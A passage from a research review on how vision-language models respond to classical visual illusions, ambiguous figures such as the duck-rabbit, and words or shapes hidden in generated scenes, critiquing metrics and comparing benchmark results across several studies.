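The smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is the clearest problem for this interpretation. Its accuracy fell by 8 points on illusions, from 22.41 to 14.07 percent, and by 64 points on controls, from 74.48 to 10.72 percent, although Sun and colleagues describe the two declines as nearly identical. Its R of 0.13 is low because its accuracy on illusions had little room to fall. Even a fall to zero would have produced an R of only 0.35, however strongly memory was influencing the answers. The model's score on the altered controls suggests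 that its vision may well be weak, but its low R is not further evidence of that.

R also ignores direction, since the formula uses absolute values. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, has an R of 1.15 on the size illusions, which puts it on the "memory" side of the line. But its accuracy rose from 19.83 percent on the originals to 66.94 percent on the altered versions, whereas a model reciting "they are equal" would become less accurate.

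An R close to 1 is no better evidence of competition. It means that two falls were about the same size. A model with no memory of illusions would also score 1 if it missed differences equally often with and without inducers.

The most damaging evidence comes from scores on single figures, which Sun and colleagues publish for two of the illusions. Applying their formula to those scores gives very different values from the averages:

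| Model | R over all 27 illusions | R for Müller-Lyer | R for Ebbinghaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.97 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.01 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

On the Müller-Lyer figure, Claude's higher R makes it look far more dominated by memory than GPT-5. Accuracy on the altered version fell to 3 percent for Claude and 1 percent for GPT-5, but Claude got 88 percent of the altered controls right and GPT-5 only 55 percent. Claude's R is higher because it compares plain lines better. Qwen3-VL-235B got 99 percent of the altered Müller-Lyer figures right and none of the altered Ebbinghaus figures. A single cause per model family can't explain both results. An average R can hide such differences, as average accuracy can.

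They also looked at how accuracy changed as the alteration got stronger. GPT-5 stayed between 0 and 5 percent on altered illusions at every strength, while Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 22 to 40 percent, which they take as a sign that visual evidence was affecting its answers. But on the plain shapes used as controls, accuracy fell as the change grew, from about 70 to 25 percent for GPT-5 and from 70 to 20 percent for Claude, even though a bigger difference should be easier to see. Until someone explains this decline, the curves don't reliably show what either model was doing.

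Even so, GPT-5 gets 52 percent of altered shapes right without inducers and only 4 percent with them. It is therefore responding to the inducers, and the obvious explanation is that it remembers the answer "equal". Sun and colleagues have established that memory plays a large part in such failures, but not that Claude and Qwen fail for different reasons.

A further test removed the lines and kept only the fins. Asked whether the two lines were equal, GPT-5 answered yes every time. The fins still mark out two equal spans that a model could compare, so this may not be the "pure hallucination" Sun and colleagues call it. The Ebbinghaus version is stronger evidence of hallucination, because removing the two central circles leaves only the surroundings to compare, and those differ in size. GPT-5 still called the missing circles equal every time, while the Claude and Qwen models never did.

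### What happens when a model is asked to go by sight

In another part of the VI-Probe experiment, Sun and colleagues added an instruction to disregard prior knowledge and typical patterns. It began: "Base your judgment exclusively on direct visual perception of the image." GPT-5's scores on the size illusions almost reversed:

| Image | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
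| Original illusion (objects equal) | 98.35% | 14.05% |
| Altered illusion (objects different) | 1.98% | 65.95% |
| Control (objects equal) | 100% | 100% |
| Altered control (objects different) | 59.92% | 65.37% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 switches between two modes, retrieving a memory or analysing the image. The second and fourth rows support this conclusion. When given the instruction, GPT-5 spotted real differences about equally often with and without inducers, so it already had the ability to see them.

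The first row is harder to reconcile with that account. Careful visual analysis of two equal lines should find them equal, and it did whenever there were no inducers. With inducers, GPT-5 stopped giving the right answer on six out of seven images. Either the inducers distorted its comparison, as they distort a person's, or it took the instruction as a request to report how the figure looks and recalled that the lines look unequal. An instruction to go by sight nearly turns the physical question into the appearance question, and VI-Probe wasn't designed to tell the two apart.

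### An instruction ladder

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) systematically varied the question while keeping the pictures fixed. The experiment used new drawings of 25 classical illusions, so no model could have seen the exact images before. Each illusion came in a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the elements that cause the illusion. Reversing the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, swaps the fins between the two lines, so that the other line looks longer. Each version had four renderings with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

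Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels, or rungs. For two lines, one above the other, they were as follows.

| Rung | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact (the line that the illusion makes look shorter is really slightly longer), then "Even so, which line looks longer?" |
| 0 | Only "Which line looks longer?" |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | The physical question: "Which line is actually longer?" |
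| 3 | The information that this is an illusion |
| 4 | The kind of illusion |
| 5 | The name of the illusion |
| 6 | The truth (the lines are the same length), then "Even so, which line looks longer?" |

Every rung except the physical question is about appearance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 each answered with and without thinking, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Three wordings per rung and 16 repeats gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each of the four combinations of model and thinking setting, or 460,800 in total.

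The physical question drew almost no illusion answers. The appearance questions brought them back, even when the prompt had just stated the truth:

| Setting | Illusion answers to the physical question | Illusion answers after the truth | D after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 |
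| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 |

The share of illusion answers can mislead. A prompt that says the lines are equal and then asks which looks longer "even so" practically invites the model to pick one, and a model that always picks the top line will agree with the illusion half the time. The direction measure D corrects for this. It counts only the answers that name a side:

D = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

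Watanabe pools the normal and reversed images before calculating D. Suppose a model answers "top" for 100 normal and 100 reversed images. The illusion favours the top line in the first hundred and the bottom line in the second, so D is 100/200 = 0.5. A model that switches its answer when the fins are reversed, always choosing the line the illusion favours, gets a D of 1. Haiku without thinking gave many illusion answers, but its D of 0.55 is barely above the 0.5 it would get by always giving the same answer.

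D applies to 13 of the illusions. The other 12 have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move, so there is no side to name. For these, Watanabe subtracts the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images, so a model that answers yes whenever it recognises the general shape scores zero. Sonnet with thinking averaged 0.33 after the truth (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.57), a much weaker result than its D.

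On at least one of the two measures, Sonnet with thinking showed an effect that depended on the picture for 16 of the 25 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker-shadow figures. In the checker shadow, two squares of the same grey look different because one lies in a shadow.

### The controls that also drew the illusion answer

For five figures, the models apparently answered by recognising the figure. The Fraser spiral is a set of concentric circles that looks like a spiral because the circles are made of twisted cords. Without the twist, people see ordinary circles, but the models still reported a spiral. They also reported movement in versions of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings that lack the features that make the originals seem to move. In every setting, 94 to 100 percent of the models' answers to the controls for these three figures reported the illusion.

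The fourth is the Kanizsa triangle, in which notches cut into three discs suggest the corners of a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which destroys the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90 percent of the time. Sonnet reported one more often for these controls than for the real illusion. Three discs placed at the corners of a triangle could loosely be called a triangle, but neither that definition nor human-like vision would explain the higher rate for the controls.

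The two models responded differently to rotating snakes, which are rings of coloured segments that appear to turn. Both models said in 92 to 100 percent of their answers that the motionless control rotated. On the real illusion, Haiku named the same direction of rotation whichever way the pattern was drawn. Sonnet with thinking named the direction predicted by the order of light and dark segments, with a D of 0.99, so it was using a fairly subtle detail of the picture even though it also reported rotation in the control. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they named the illusion and its "typical" answer before giving their own.

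### Whether the two experiments conflict

The models tested in VI-Probe seem to miss nearly all changes to a famous illusion figure, while those in Watanabe's study seem to measure accurately and to report appearances much as people do. Most of this difference disappears when the tests are matched by what their pictures showed.

| Picture | GPT-5 in VI-Probe, physical question | Sonnet 5.5 in Watanabe's test |
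|---|---|---|
| Inducers, objects equal | 91.72% right | Under 1% illusion answers to the physical question |
| Inducers, objects different | 4.45% right | Not tested |
| No inducers, objects different | 52.24% right | 99 to 100% right |

Watanabe describes the models as resolving real 10 percent differences "in the same displays", but those differences occur only in control images, which have no inducers. Watanabe's test therefore has no counterpart to the second row, inducers with a real difference, where VI-Probe's models failed. A model that answers "they are equal" whenever it recognises a figure would do perfectly on Watanabe's physical question, because that was the right answer for every picture with inducers. The near-absence of illusion answers to that question is equally compatible with accurate measurement and with memory.

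The last row shows a real difference, which could have several causes. One is model generation, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 45.10 percent of VI-Probe's altered controls right, while Sonnet 5.5 got at least 99 percent of Watanabe's. Wording and scoring also differed. VI-Probe's questions were about whether objects were equal, and its scoring required two consistent answers, while Watanabe asked which one looked larger and scored each answer separately. The choice of figures matters too, since Sonnet 4.5 already scored 94 percent on plain Müller-Lyer lines. If VI-Probe's changes did range from 10 to 50 percent, they were at least as large as Watanabe's, which were all 10 percent, so the size of the change can't explain why VI-Probe was harder, at least for those lines.

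It is unclear whether the newest models would still fail on altered illusions. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model between the two generations, on 63 images from a challenge based on VI-Probe. It scored 62.75 percent, where guessing gives about 50, before edits to the images and prompts raised the score to 98.41. The weakness evidently remained in the spring of 2026. A small addition to Watanabe's experiment would settle the question for the 5.5 models. Researchers could keep the fins, lengthen one line by 10 percent and ask which line is actually longer.

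The two experiments agree closely on the effect of wording. GPT-5 changed its answers about equal objects when Sun and colleagues told it to go by sight, and Claude changed its answers when Watanabe asked how things look. Neither model's answers about plain shapes changed much. So models from two developers can give either of two answers about a famous illusion, depending on how the question is phrased.

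### Seeing the illusion or knowing how people describe it

The remaining dispute is about how to explain VLMs' answers about how a figure looks. A VLM's vision may distort lengths and shades in roughly the way human vision does, or the model may have learned what people say about such figures and reproduce it.

Several findings favour perception over memory. When Watanabe reversed the inducers in drawings that had never been online, Sonnet's answers followed the change. On control images, Sonnet mostly accepted a false fact about which side was larger, naming that side in about 84 percent of the answers that named a side. On illusion images, it mostly ignored the false fact, which always pointed away from the illusion. *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* also found human-like biases in every VLM it tested, using a dataset of 19,000 generated images. Perception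 is plausible too because, as Shinozaki and colleagues note, neural networks that process only images and were never trained on captions reproduce some classical illusions.

But a high D doesn't require distorted vision. Suppose a model has learned the rule that the line with outward fins looks longer. It finds the outward fins in a new drawing and names that line. When Watanabe swaps the fins, the answer moves with them, and D is 1. The model only needs to see well enough to locate the fins, and its impression of the lines' lengths could be perfectly accurate. It could also give the same answer after being told that the lines are equal, since textbooks say that they are equal and still look different.

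Haiku's results fit this second reading better. Its D on the Müller-Lyer figure after the truth was 0.41 without thinking and 0.81 with thinking. If the fins distorted the image vectors themselves, the bias should be there before any reasoning begins, whereas reasoning in words helps to retrieve a learned rule. Sonnet's result weakens this argument somewhat, because its D on that figure was 1.00 with thinking off, though a larger model may be able to apply the rule without spelling it out.

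The effect of the warning at rung 1 is also suggestive. The models were asked how the figure looks but warned not to be fooled, and the warning reduced the illusion answers, most strongly when the models were thinking. A person given the same warning still sees unequal lines. However, the models may have taken the warning as a hint to report the lines' actual lengths, as people also do.

Some famous figures fit neither reading neatly. Sonnet's D on the Ponzo illusion was between 0.46 and 0.50, although this is a standard textbook illusion that works on most people when drawn well. A model that gives the same answer even when the figure is turned round would score 0.50. Sonnet's result therefore looks like memory of a stock answer rather than either a rule applied to the picture or a distortion. In the Jastrow figure, the lower of two identical curved shapes looks larger. Sonnet rarely chose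 a side when asked the neutral question about this figure, and when it did, it mostly chose against the illusion.

*Quantifying Semantic Priors vs Visual Evidence in Visual Language Models* measured how strong the influence of memory can be. It independently varied how closely a figure resembles the textbook version and how large the real difference is, then fitted curves to the error rates. Closer resemblance produced many more errors, and the real difference had to become several times larger to offset even part of that increase.

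On present evidence, the description reading explains more. With one mechanism, it accounts for the appearance answers, the controls that drew the same answers, the 2024 look-alikes and the failures on altered figures. The perception reading accounts for only the appearance answers unless memory is added as a second mechanism. Watanabe thinks both may contribute and concludes that the data can't separate them. Watanabe also collected no human answers and tested models from only one developer.

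Measuring the illusion's size could separate seeing the illusion from remembering it. For a person, the two lines look equal once the shorter-looking one is lengthened by a certain amount, and this balance point shifts with the angle of the fins. If a model's vision distorts the lines, its balance point should shift with the angle too. A model applying a remembered rule would keep naming the line with the outward fins as longer until the real difference was large enough to detect, at roughly the same point for every angle. Watanabe's drawing program already has settings for the length and angle of the fins, so the experiment needs only new images.

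## Experiments with ambiguous figures

No measurement can determine what an ambiguous figure shows. A model that calls the duck-rabbit a duck isn't wrong, so researchers can't test it on accuracy. Instead, they record which reading the model gives, what makes the reading change and whether the model ever gives both, then compare the results with people's responses.

### What people report

The duck-rabbit first appeared in a German engraving of 1892, and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow made it famous in 1899. In *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, Wiseman and Watt (2025) asked 300 people what they saw first. Of these, 213 said a duck, 85 said a rabbit and two said neither.

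People see the Necker cube, a wireframe drawing, either from above or from below. *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements during viewing* reports that each interpretation lasts a few seconds before the other replaces it. Where people look affects what they see. Hsu and Chen (2025), in *Eye-movement patterns for perceiving bistable figures*, tracked viewers' eyes and found that they looked at different parts of a figure depending on what they saw in it, and that their gaze moved to another region before their interpretation switched. Masking the part that a viewer was attending to made switches more frequent. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* tested whether gaze influences interpretation by making 24 people look at particular spots. This biased what they saw when the results for four figures were combined, but the evidence for the duck-rabbit alone was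 weak.

Orientation and context also affect what people see in an ambiguous figure. In *How does the mind handle uncertainty in ambiguous figures?*, Moreno Sánchez, Aznar Casanova and Torro Alves (2016) briefly showed people 17 rotations of one figure, and their answers shifted gradually with the angle. Wiseman and Watt describe a 1993 Swiss study in which people tended to see a rabbit around Easter and a duck in October.

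### A first test across twelve models

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, ran the first broad test on models. They collected 29 ambiguous images, made 121 altered versions of each and tested twelve models from six families. Three of the twelve were versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions but can't write text. The other nine were VLMs. For these, the researchers supplied two labels, such as "a vase" and "two faces", and measured the model's loss L on each, a number that is lower when the model finds the label more probable. They then turned the two losses into a preference:

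P(A) = e^(−L_A) / (e^(−L_A) + e^(−L_B))

If label A has a loss of 4 and label B a loss of 5, the model prefers A by 73 percent to 27.

Most models clearly preferred one reading of an ambiguous figure, though the two Idefics models and the larger LLaVA model were more balanced. Averaged over all twelve models, the preference was 64 percent for two faces over a vase, 61 percent for the duck over the rabbit, and 51 percent for the young woman over the old one. These averages understate individual models' preferences because some models leaned in opposite directions. When asked to describe a figure, most models mentioned only one reading or none.

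Changes to brightness, tint and resolution had little effect except on the CLIP models, while rotation had a larger effect. The strongest alterations left only a single flat colour, yet most models still showed similar preferences. Since no figure was visible, those preferences must have come from the labels.

Changing the labels had a larger effect. With synonyms, the average preference for the duck rose from 61 to 81 percent. In a figure that shows either a grimacing face or a beggar, the preference for the face rose from 26 to 94 percent when "panhandler" replaced "beggar". Rewording the prompt around the labels barely changed the averages, although it changed the results for some models a good deal. However, the method alone makes a label effect likely, because loss measures how probable a phrase is, and "panhandler" is a rare word that would have a high loss whatever the picture showed.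 So the result is better evidence that language affects these scores than that it affects what information a model takes from the image.

Panagopoulou and colleagues also conclude that models and people prefer different readings, but part of that comparison relies on three student annotators. The annotators saw the faces first in 89 percent of their answers about the vase figure, whereas 103 of Wiseman and Watt's 300 participants (34 percent) did. The two studies may have used different drawings, but three people are too few to set a human baseline. A better comparison used eight versions of the vase that other researchers had shown to 70 people. Those people favoured the vase when the faces merged into a continuous background. The models did not show this preference, either individually or on average.

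### Fifty figures that no model could have memorised

A model shown a famous picture such as the duck-rabbit may answer from memory. Ullman had found that models report illusions even in look-alikes that contain none. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, therefore tested new figures alongside the duck-rabbit. The new figures were Visual Anagrams, pictures that an image generator produces to fit one description upright and another when rotated. These were generated to show a duck's head upright and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn.

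They kept the 50 of 100 candidates in which GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, identified a duck or similar bird in one orientation and a rabbit in the other, at least four times out of five for each orientation. They then made three control images for each figure in the same style: a duck and a rabbit side by side, the duck alone, and the rabbit alone. They report no human interpretations of the new figures, so it is an assumption that people find them ambiguous in the same way.

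The researchers mainly tested five LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which share a vision encoder but use different language models. They also tested four models from other families as a check. The usual prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word", and the answer had to begin "I see a". The researchers then recorded the probability of each possible next word, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

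**Rotation.** On the famous duck-rabbit figure in its usual position, all five LLaVA models leaned towards the duck, but a slight turn switched their preference to the rabbit. Each of the nine tested models switched from one animal to the other at a clear angle on 37 to 44 of the 50 new figures. The side-by-side controls showed no such reversal. Some reversals were expected because GPT-5-nano had selected figures that it read differently at the two ends of the rotation, but the nine tested models had no part in that selection.

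To imitate a shift of gaze, Takatsuki and colleagues drew a small red circle at one position after another on the duck-rabbit figure. A circle near the rabbit's mouth favoured "rabbit" and one near the beak favoured "duck", much like Hsu and Chen's map of where people look when they see each animal. The two maps were compared only by eye, without calculating a correlation, and the match was less clear in two of the four models from outside the LLaVA family. The LLaVA models all use an encoder from the CLIP family, which earlier work had found to respond to red circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. A circle also imitates gaze poorly, because a person who looks at the beak sees it more sharply than the rest, while the model receives the whole figure at the same resolution plus a circle.

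Verbal hints in the question, such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter", pushed the answer towards the rabbit. Hints about the first letter generally worked better than hints about meaning. Hints worked well only when the picture could be seen as the hinted animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letter hints raised the probability of that animal to 23 to 43 percent on the ambiguous figures, but to just 3 to 5 percent on pictures that showed only the other animal. With a plain rabbit and the hint "d", the model shifted towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" instead of "duck".

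The effect of the Easter hint resembles the Swiss finding, but "It's not Easter" did not reverse the shift towards the rabbit. The effect therefore looks more like an association between the words "Easter" and "rabbit" than an expectation about the season.

### One animal or two

Takatsuki and colleagues call the effects of rotation, circles and hints modulability. They also tested exclusivity, meaning that a report commits to one reading. To measure it, they had each model generate its eight most probable continuations of "I see a" and calculated how much of the probability went to continuations that named more than one animal.

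LLaVA-1.5-7B named both animals about 10 percent of the time on the new figures at the angle where the two readings were balanced, and less often at other angles. The other four LLaVA models did so 3 percent of the time or less. On the side-by-side controls, all five named both at least 98 percent of the time, so they were able to list two animals after "I see a". Adding "There are two animals" raised the share for ambiguous figures to between 37 and 56 percent in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but had little effect on three of the models from other families.

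One possible reason is that the models treat the figure as a single object, which can have only one identity. When asked how many objects were in the image, all five LLaVA models strongly favoured "1" for the ambiguous figures and "2" for the controls. The models differed on another kind of figure, the raven-bear, which resembles a yin-yang symbol. One region forms a bird and the other a bear, so either one or two is a reasonable count.

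| Model | Probability of answering "1" | Share naming more than one animal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35% | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 84% | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 94% | 0% |

The models that identified one object in the picture also named one animal. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five models and one picture. The Vicuna model only partly fits the pattern, since it favored one object but often named both animals.

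### What happens inside the model

To find out how the reports arise, Takatsuki and colleagues looked inside the language model, mainly that of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first used the logit lens to translate each image vector into the word it most resembled. Some patches of the duck-rabbit came out as "bird" and others as "rabbit", roughly where the drawing supports each reading. When the researchers set the vectors for one animal to zero, the probability of naming that animal fell almost to nothing. Both readings were present at once, and the model's answer depended on them. The scores for the two words rose together from about layer 20 and competed until the final layer.

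Rotating the figure or moving the red circle changed how many patches read as "bird" and how many as "rabbit", and the model's preference broadly followed the balance between the two. Changes to the picture therefore seem to affect the model's preference by changing the visual evidence.

A hint mostly makes the model more likely to choose a particular word, and hardly changes which parts of the image the model consults. The researchers had expected a hint to act rather like directed gaze, by changing the model's queries, the vectors used to find parts of the image that match words in the text. To test this, they ran the model with a useful hint ("It starts with 'd'") and a useless one ("It starts with 'x'"), then copied the queries from the second run into the first. If hints worked by changing the queries, this should have removed the useful hint's effect, but it removed only about 3 percent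 of it. Further swaps showed that the hint's information passes from the hint to the end of the text between layers 15 and 20.

To study why the model reports only one animal at a time, Takatsuki and colleagues copied single image vectors from the side-by-side control into the run on the ambiguous figure. They checked whether "2" became more likely relative to "1" as the answer to the counting question, and whether "and" became more likely relative to a full stop after the first animal. A few vectors caused both changes, and most of them were not the ones that read as "bird" or "rabbit". The researchers infer that counting and one-at-a-time reporting share a cause.

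That seems right, but it doesn't show that the count determines the report. Every transplanted vector came from a picture with two animals, so it may have carried evidence of a second animal, which then influenced counting and listing separately. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some vectors affected the choice between "and" and the full stop but barely affected the count, so the count cannot be the only factor.

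*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) examined an earlier stage, the output of the vision encoder, in one LLaVA model. Features for both readings were active in 50 of 69 figures, but the threshold was lenient. A reading counted as active if its features exceeded their median level in pictures of the opposite reading, and up to half of those unambiguous pictures would also pass this test. The duck-rabbit result is more convincing because both readings were active in all 12 versions, even though 92 percent of the captions described a duck.

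Agate then strengthened the rabbit features, and a third of the captions changed to rabbit. The same treatment never led the model to describe the woman in the young-old figure as either young or old. For ten figures, including several of the young-old kind, the model had almost never mentioned either reading in its captions. It picked a reading for all ten when a question offered two, so a forced choice can produce a commitment that an open question would not.

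### How far the likeness goes

Models and people respond most alike when the picture changes. Rotating it shifts both from seeing one animal to seeing the other, and local features seem to support the same readings in both. Takatsuki and colleagues point out that neither property is unique to ambiguous figures. Any system that weighs visual evidence and gives each object one name would behave in much the same way.

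Exclusivity may differ between models and people. For people, it means seeing only one animal at a time. Many people who look at two identical duck-rabbits side by side can't at first see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit, though the phrase "duck eats rabbit" helps. But a person who has seen the figure switch knows that it can be either animal, and might well write down both when asked to list every animal in the image. The models were asked to do this and usually listed one. Nobody has asked people to do the same, so it is unclear whether their answers would match the models'.

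These models also showed nothing like switching. Telling a model to look again or sampling another answer can change its answer, but the new one draws on the same image vectors. Repeated answers are also a poor measure of ambiguity. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found on general question-answering benchmarks that overconfident image vectors keep repeated answers too uniform. They got better estimates of uncertainty by altering the image slightly each time. A fairer test of switching would need a model that chooses where to crop and zoom, so that it takes in new visual evidence as a moving eye does. Researchers could also show a model the figure turning clockwise and then anticlockwise, to see whether its earlier reading carries over, as people's readings can.

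The models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier. None of the nine identified the duck-rabbit as an illusion when asked to describe it, which made them convenient to test but unrepresentative of current systems. A frontier model may well recognise the figure and name both animals from memory, so its answer would reveal little about how it resolves ambiguity. The 50 new figures would avoid that problem, but Takatsuki and colleagues did not test a frontier model on them.

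## Recognition tests with hidden words and shapes

Unlike the duck-rabbit, a hidden image has a right answer, because its maker chose the word or shape to hide. Researchers can therefore score models' answers as right or wrong, and the models nearly always fail. People's accuracy is harder to establish because it depends on how long they look and whether they can squint or step back.

### How a scene hides a word

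Most of the test images come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The inputs are a description of a scene, such as a mountain lake or a busy street, and a pattern, such as black letters on a white background. At each step, an add-on network called ControlNet nudges the light and dark areas of the emerging picture towards the pattern. In the finished scene, trees, shadows or windows fall where the letters are.

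The conditioning strength, w, sets how hard ControlNet pushes:

features used = generator's own features + w × ControlNet's corrections

The pattern has no effect at a strength of w = 0 and becomes easier to see as w increases. *SemVink* used strengths from 1.2 to 1.4 for its set of hidden images, HC-Bench. Below 1.2, people could not perceive the hidden content, and above 1.4, the pictures looked unnatural.

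Conditioning strength can rank images by difficulty within a set, but it can't be used to compare the difficulty of different sets. In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) embedded text in the same 200 scenes at five strengths and had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, read it. Its accuracy was 59.7 percent at a strength of 0.5, 88.6 percent at 0.9 and close to perfect at 1.2. Yet the same model read only 1.8 percent of the hidden text in HC-Bench, which was made with similar software at strengths of at least 1.2. Letter size, layout and scene evidently matter too.

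Tu and colleagues also hid characters without a generator, by filling the whole image with a texture and changing its settings slightly inside the character:

I(x, y) = T_c(x, y) inside the character, T_b(x, y) outside it

T is the texture, and c and b are its two settings, which differ in stripe width for vertical stripes and in dot size for dots. A viewer can't identify the character from any single stripe or dot, so they have to compare whole regions.

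### HC-Bench and IlluChar

HC-Bench has 112 images. Half hide words, in Latin, Chinese and other scripts, and half hide objects such as faces, animals and vehicles. *SemVink* tested 11 models on it, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly what was hidden, they scored between 0 and 5.36 percent (three of 56 images) on each half. Neither worked examples nor instructions to zoom or adjust the contrast raised the top score.

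If a model failed, the testers named the answer and asked whether it was in the image. A model could have scored 100 percent just by agreeing, but the best score was 10.71 percent, or six images out of 56. A general tendency to agree with the user therefore can't explain both this result and Ullman's, in which models accepted the false claim that an ordinary picture was an illusion.

Tu and colleagues built IlluChar, a test set of digits, English letters and Chinese characters. They also included plain versions of the same characters on a white background to check whether a model could read them at all. In the question, they told the models what kind of content to look for.

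| | Plain characters | Hidden in noise textures | Hidden in realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1% | 9.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 25.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3% | 28.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7% | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| Ten people | Not tested | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Larger characters were often harder for the models to read. In the noise textures, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4 percent of the small characters, 17.1 percent of the medium ones and 1.7 percent of the large ones, which fill at least 60 percent of the picture's width or height. A large character spreads over many patches, so each patch contains less of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, because it read almost nothing in these textures at any size.

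These groups differ in more than size. The small characters come in strings, such as eight digits in a row, while the large ones stand alone. Each background has 232 large characters, the same as the number of different characters in the set, and 170 of them are Chinese. GPT-5.2 read 77.2 percent of the large characters when they were plain, compared with 98.6 percent of the small ones. Harder characters therefore explain part of the size effect, but they don't explain one model's fall from 74 to 2 percent, because that model read over 90 percent of the plain characters at every size.

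### Results for newer models

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GestaltBench*, gave models more help. Their prompt explained that the elements of the scene also formed letters or an animal at a large scale, and told the model to look "as if from a distance or while squinting". The 11 models still did badly:

| Hidden content | Best model | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 8.38% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 2.03% | 82.86% |
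| A phrase | 17.54% (Llama 4 Maverick and LLaVA-Next-110B) | 0.88% | 88.57% |
| An animal | 5.03% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.39% | 80.00% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.1 read 11.40 percent of the phrases, far more than its successor GPT-5.5. On the animal images, the models' descriptions matched the style of the visible scene more than 90 percent of the time. They could describe the harbour or the forest path but missed the sheep formed by the scene.

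The models did much better when there was no scene. Pu and colleagues turned animal photographs into sparse black and white patches, and GLM-5V-Turbo named 88.24 percent of the animals, compared with 71.43 percent for people. So models can recognise an animal from its rough shape. They seem to fail when the shape is made out of other things that they also recognise. Animals drawn with typed characters fit this explanation fairly well, since GPT-5.5 identified fewer than 1 percent of them and people identified 68.57 percent. But the older GPT-4o identified 47.35 percent, so this difficulty varies a good deal between models.

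İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested the same kind of competition with text alone. Each of their 300 images overlays two texts, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text correctly in 80 to nearly 100 percent of images. None read more than 1 percent of the shaded texts, even with a prompt that described both layers and told the model to ignore the outlines. Shrinking the images to 64 pixels wide removed the outlines, and the models then read at least 93.7 percent of the shaded texts, so the shaded letters weren't too faint or badly drawn to read.

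The detailed prompt changed the answers, mostly for the worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from reporting 1.02 texts per image to 1.87, but got the shaded text fully right only 0.7 percent of the time. Sometimes a model picked up a few of the shaded letters and filled in the rest with plausible ones, but more often the second text had nothing to do with the image. Telling a model that something is hidden can therefore lead it to give a confident but wrong answer.

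The newest OpenAI model in any of these tests is GPT-6 Astra. Peng and colleagues tested it alongside Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,076 real images from a content moderation system, typically profile photos with web addresses or contact details worked into the picture. They scored each transcription by how close it came to the correct text:

score = 1 − d/n if d/n is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

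Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the answer, and n is the length of the longer of the two texts. Two wrong characters in an 11-character address give a score of 0.82, while six give zero. The average scores over all the images, multiplied by 100, were 22.26 for Claude Opus 5, 18.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.33 for GPT-6 Astra. Six people scored 98.6. The correct transcriptions include any openly visible text, so a model could earn some of its points without finding anything hidden.

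GPT-6 Astra's last place reflects how it answers as much as what it sees. Of its 947 failures, 561 were replies that it could not read the text or view the image. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave such replies to the original images. More than half of their failures were empty answers, in which they reported no text. A user who gets a "cannot read" reply at least knows that someone else should look.

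On the text half of HC-Bench, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 5.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.79 percent, about the same range as models from 2025.

### What reaches the model

Even when the model fails to read hidden text, its vision encoder's output contains clear information that text is present, but only weak information about which characters. Peng and colleagues made 500 pairs of generated images, with hidden text in one image of each pair, and trained probes on the vectors from Qwen3.5-9B's vision encoder. Given one image of each kind, the best probe would rank the one with text higher about 98 percent of the time. Probes trained to identify the character did much worse, at 72 percent for Chinese characters and 61 percent for Latin letters, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

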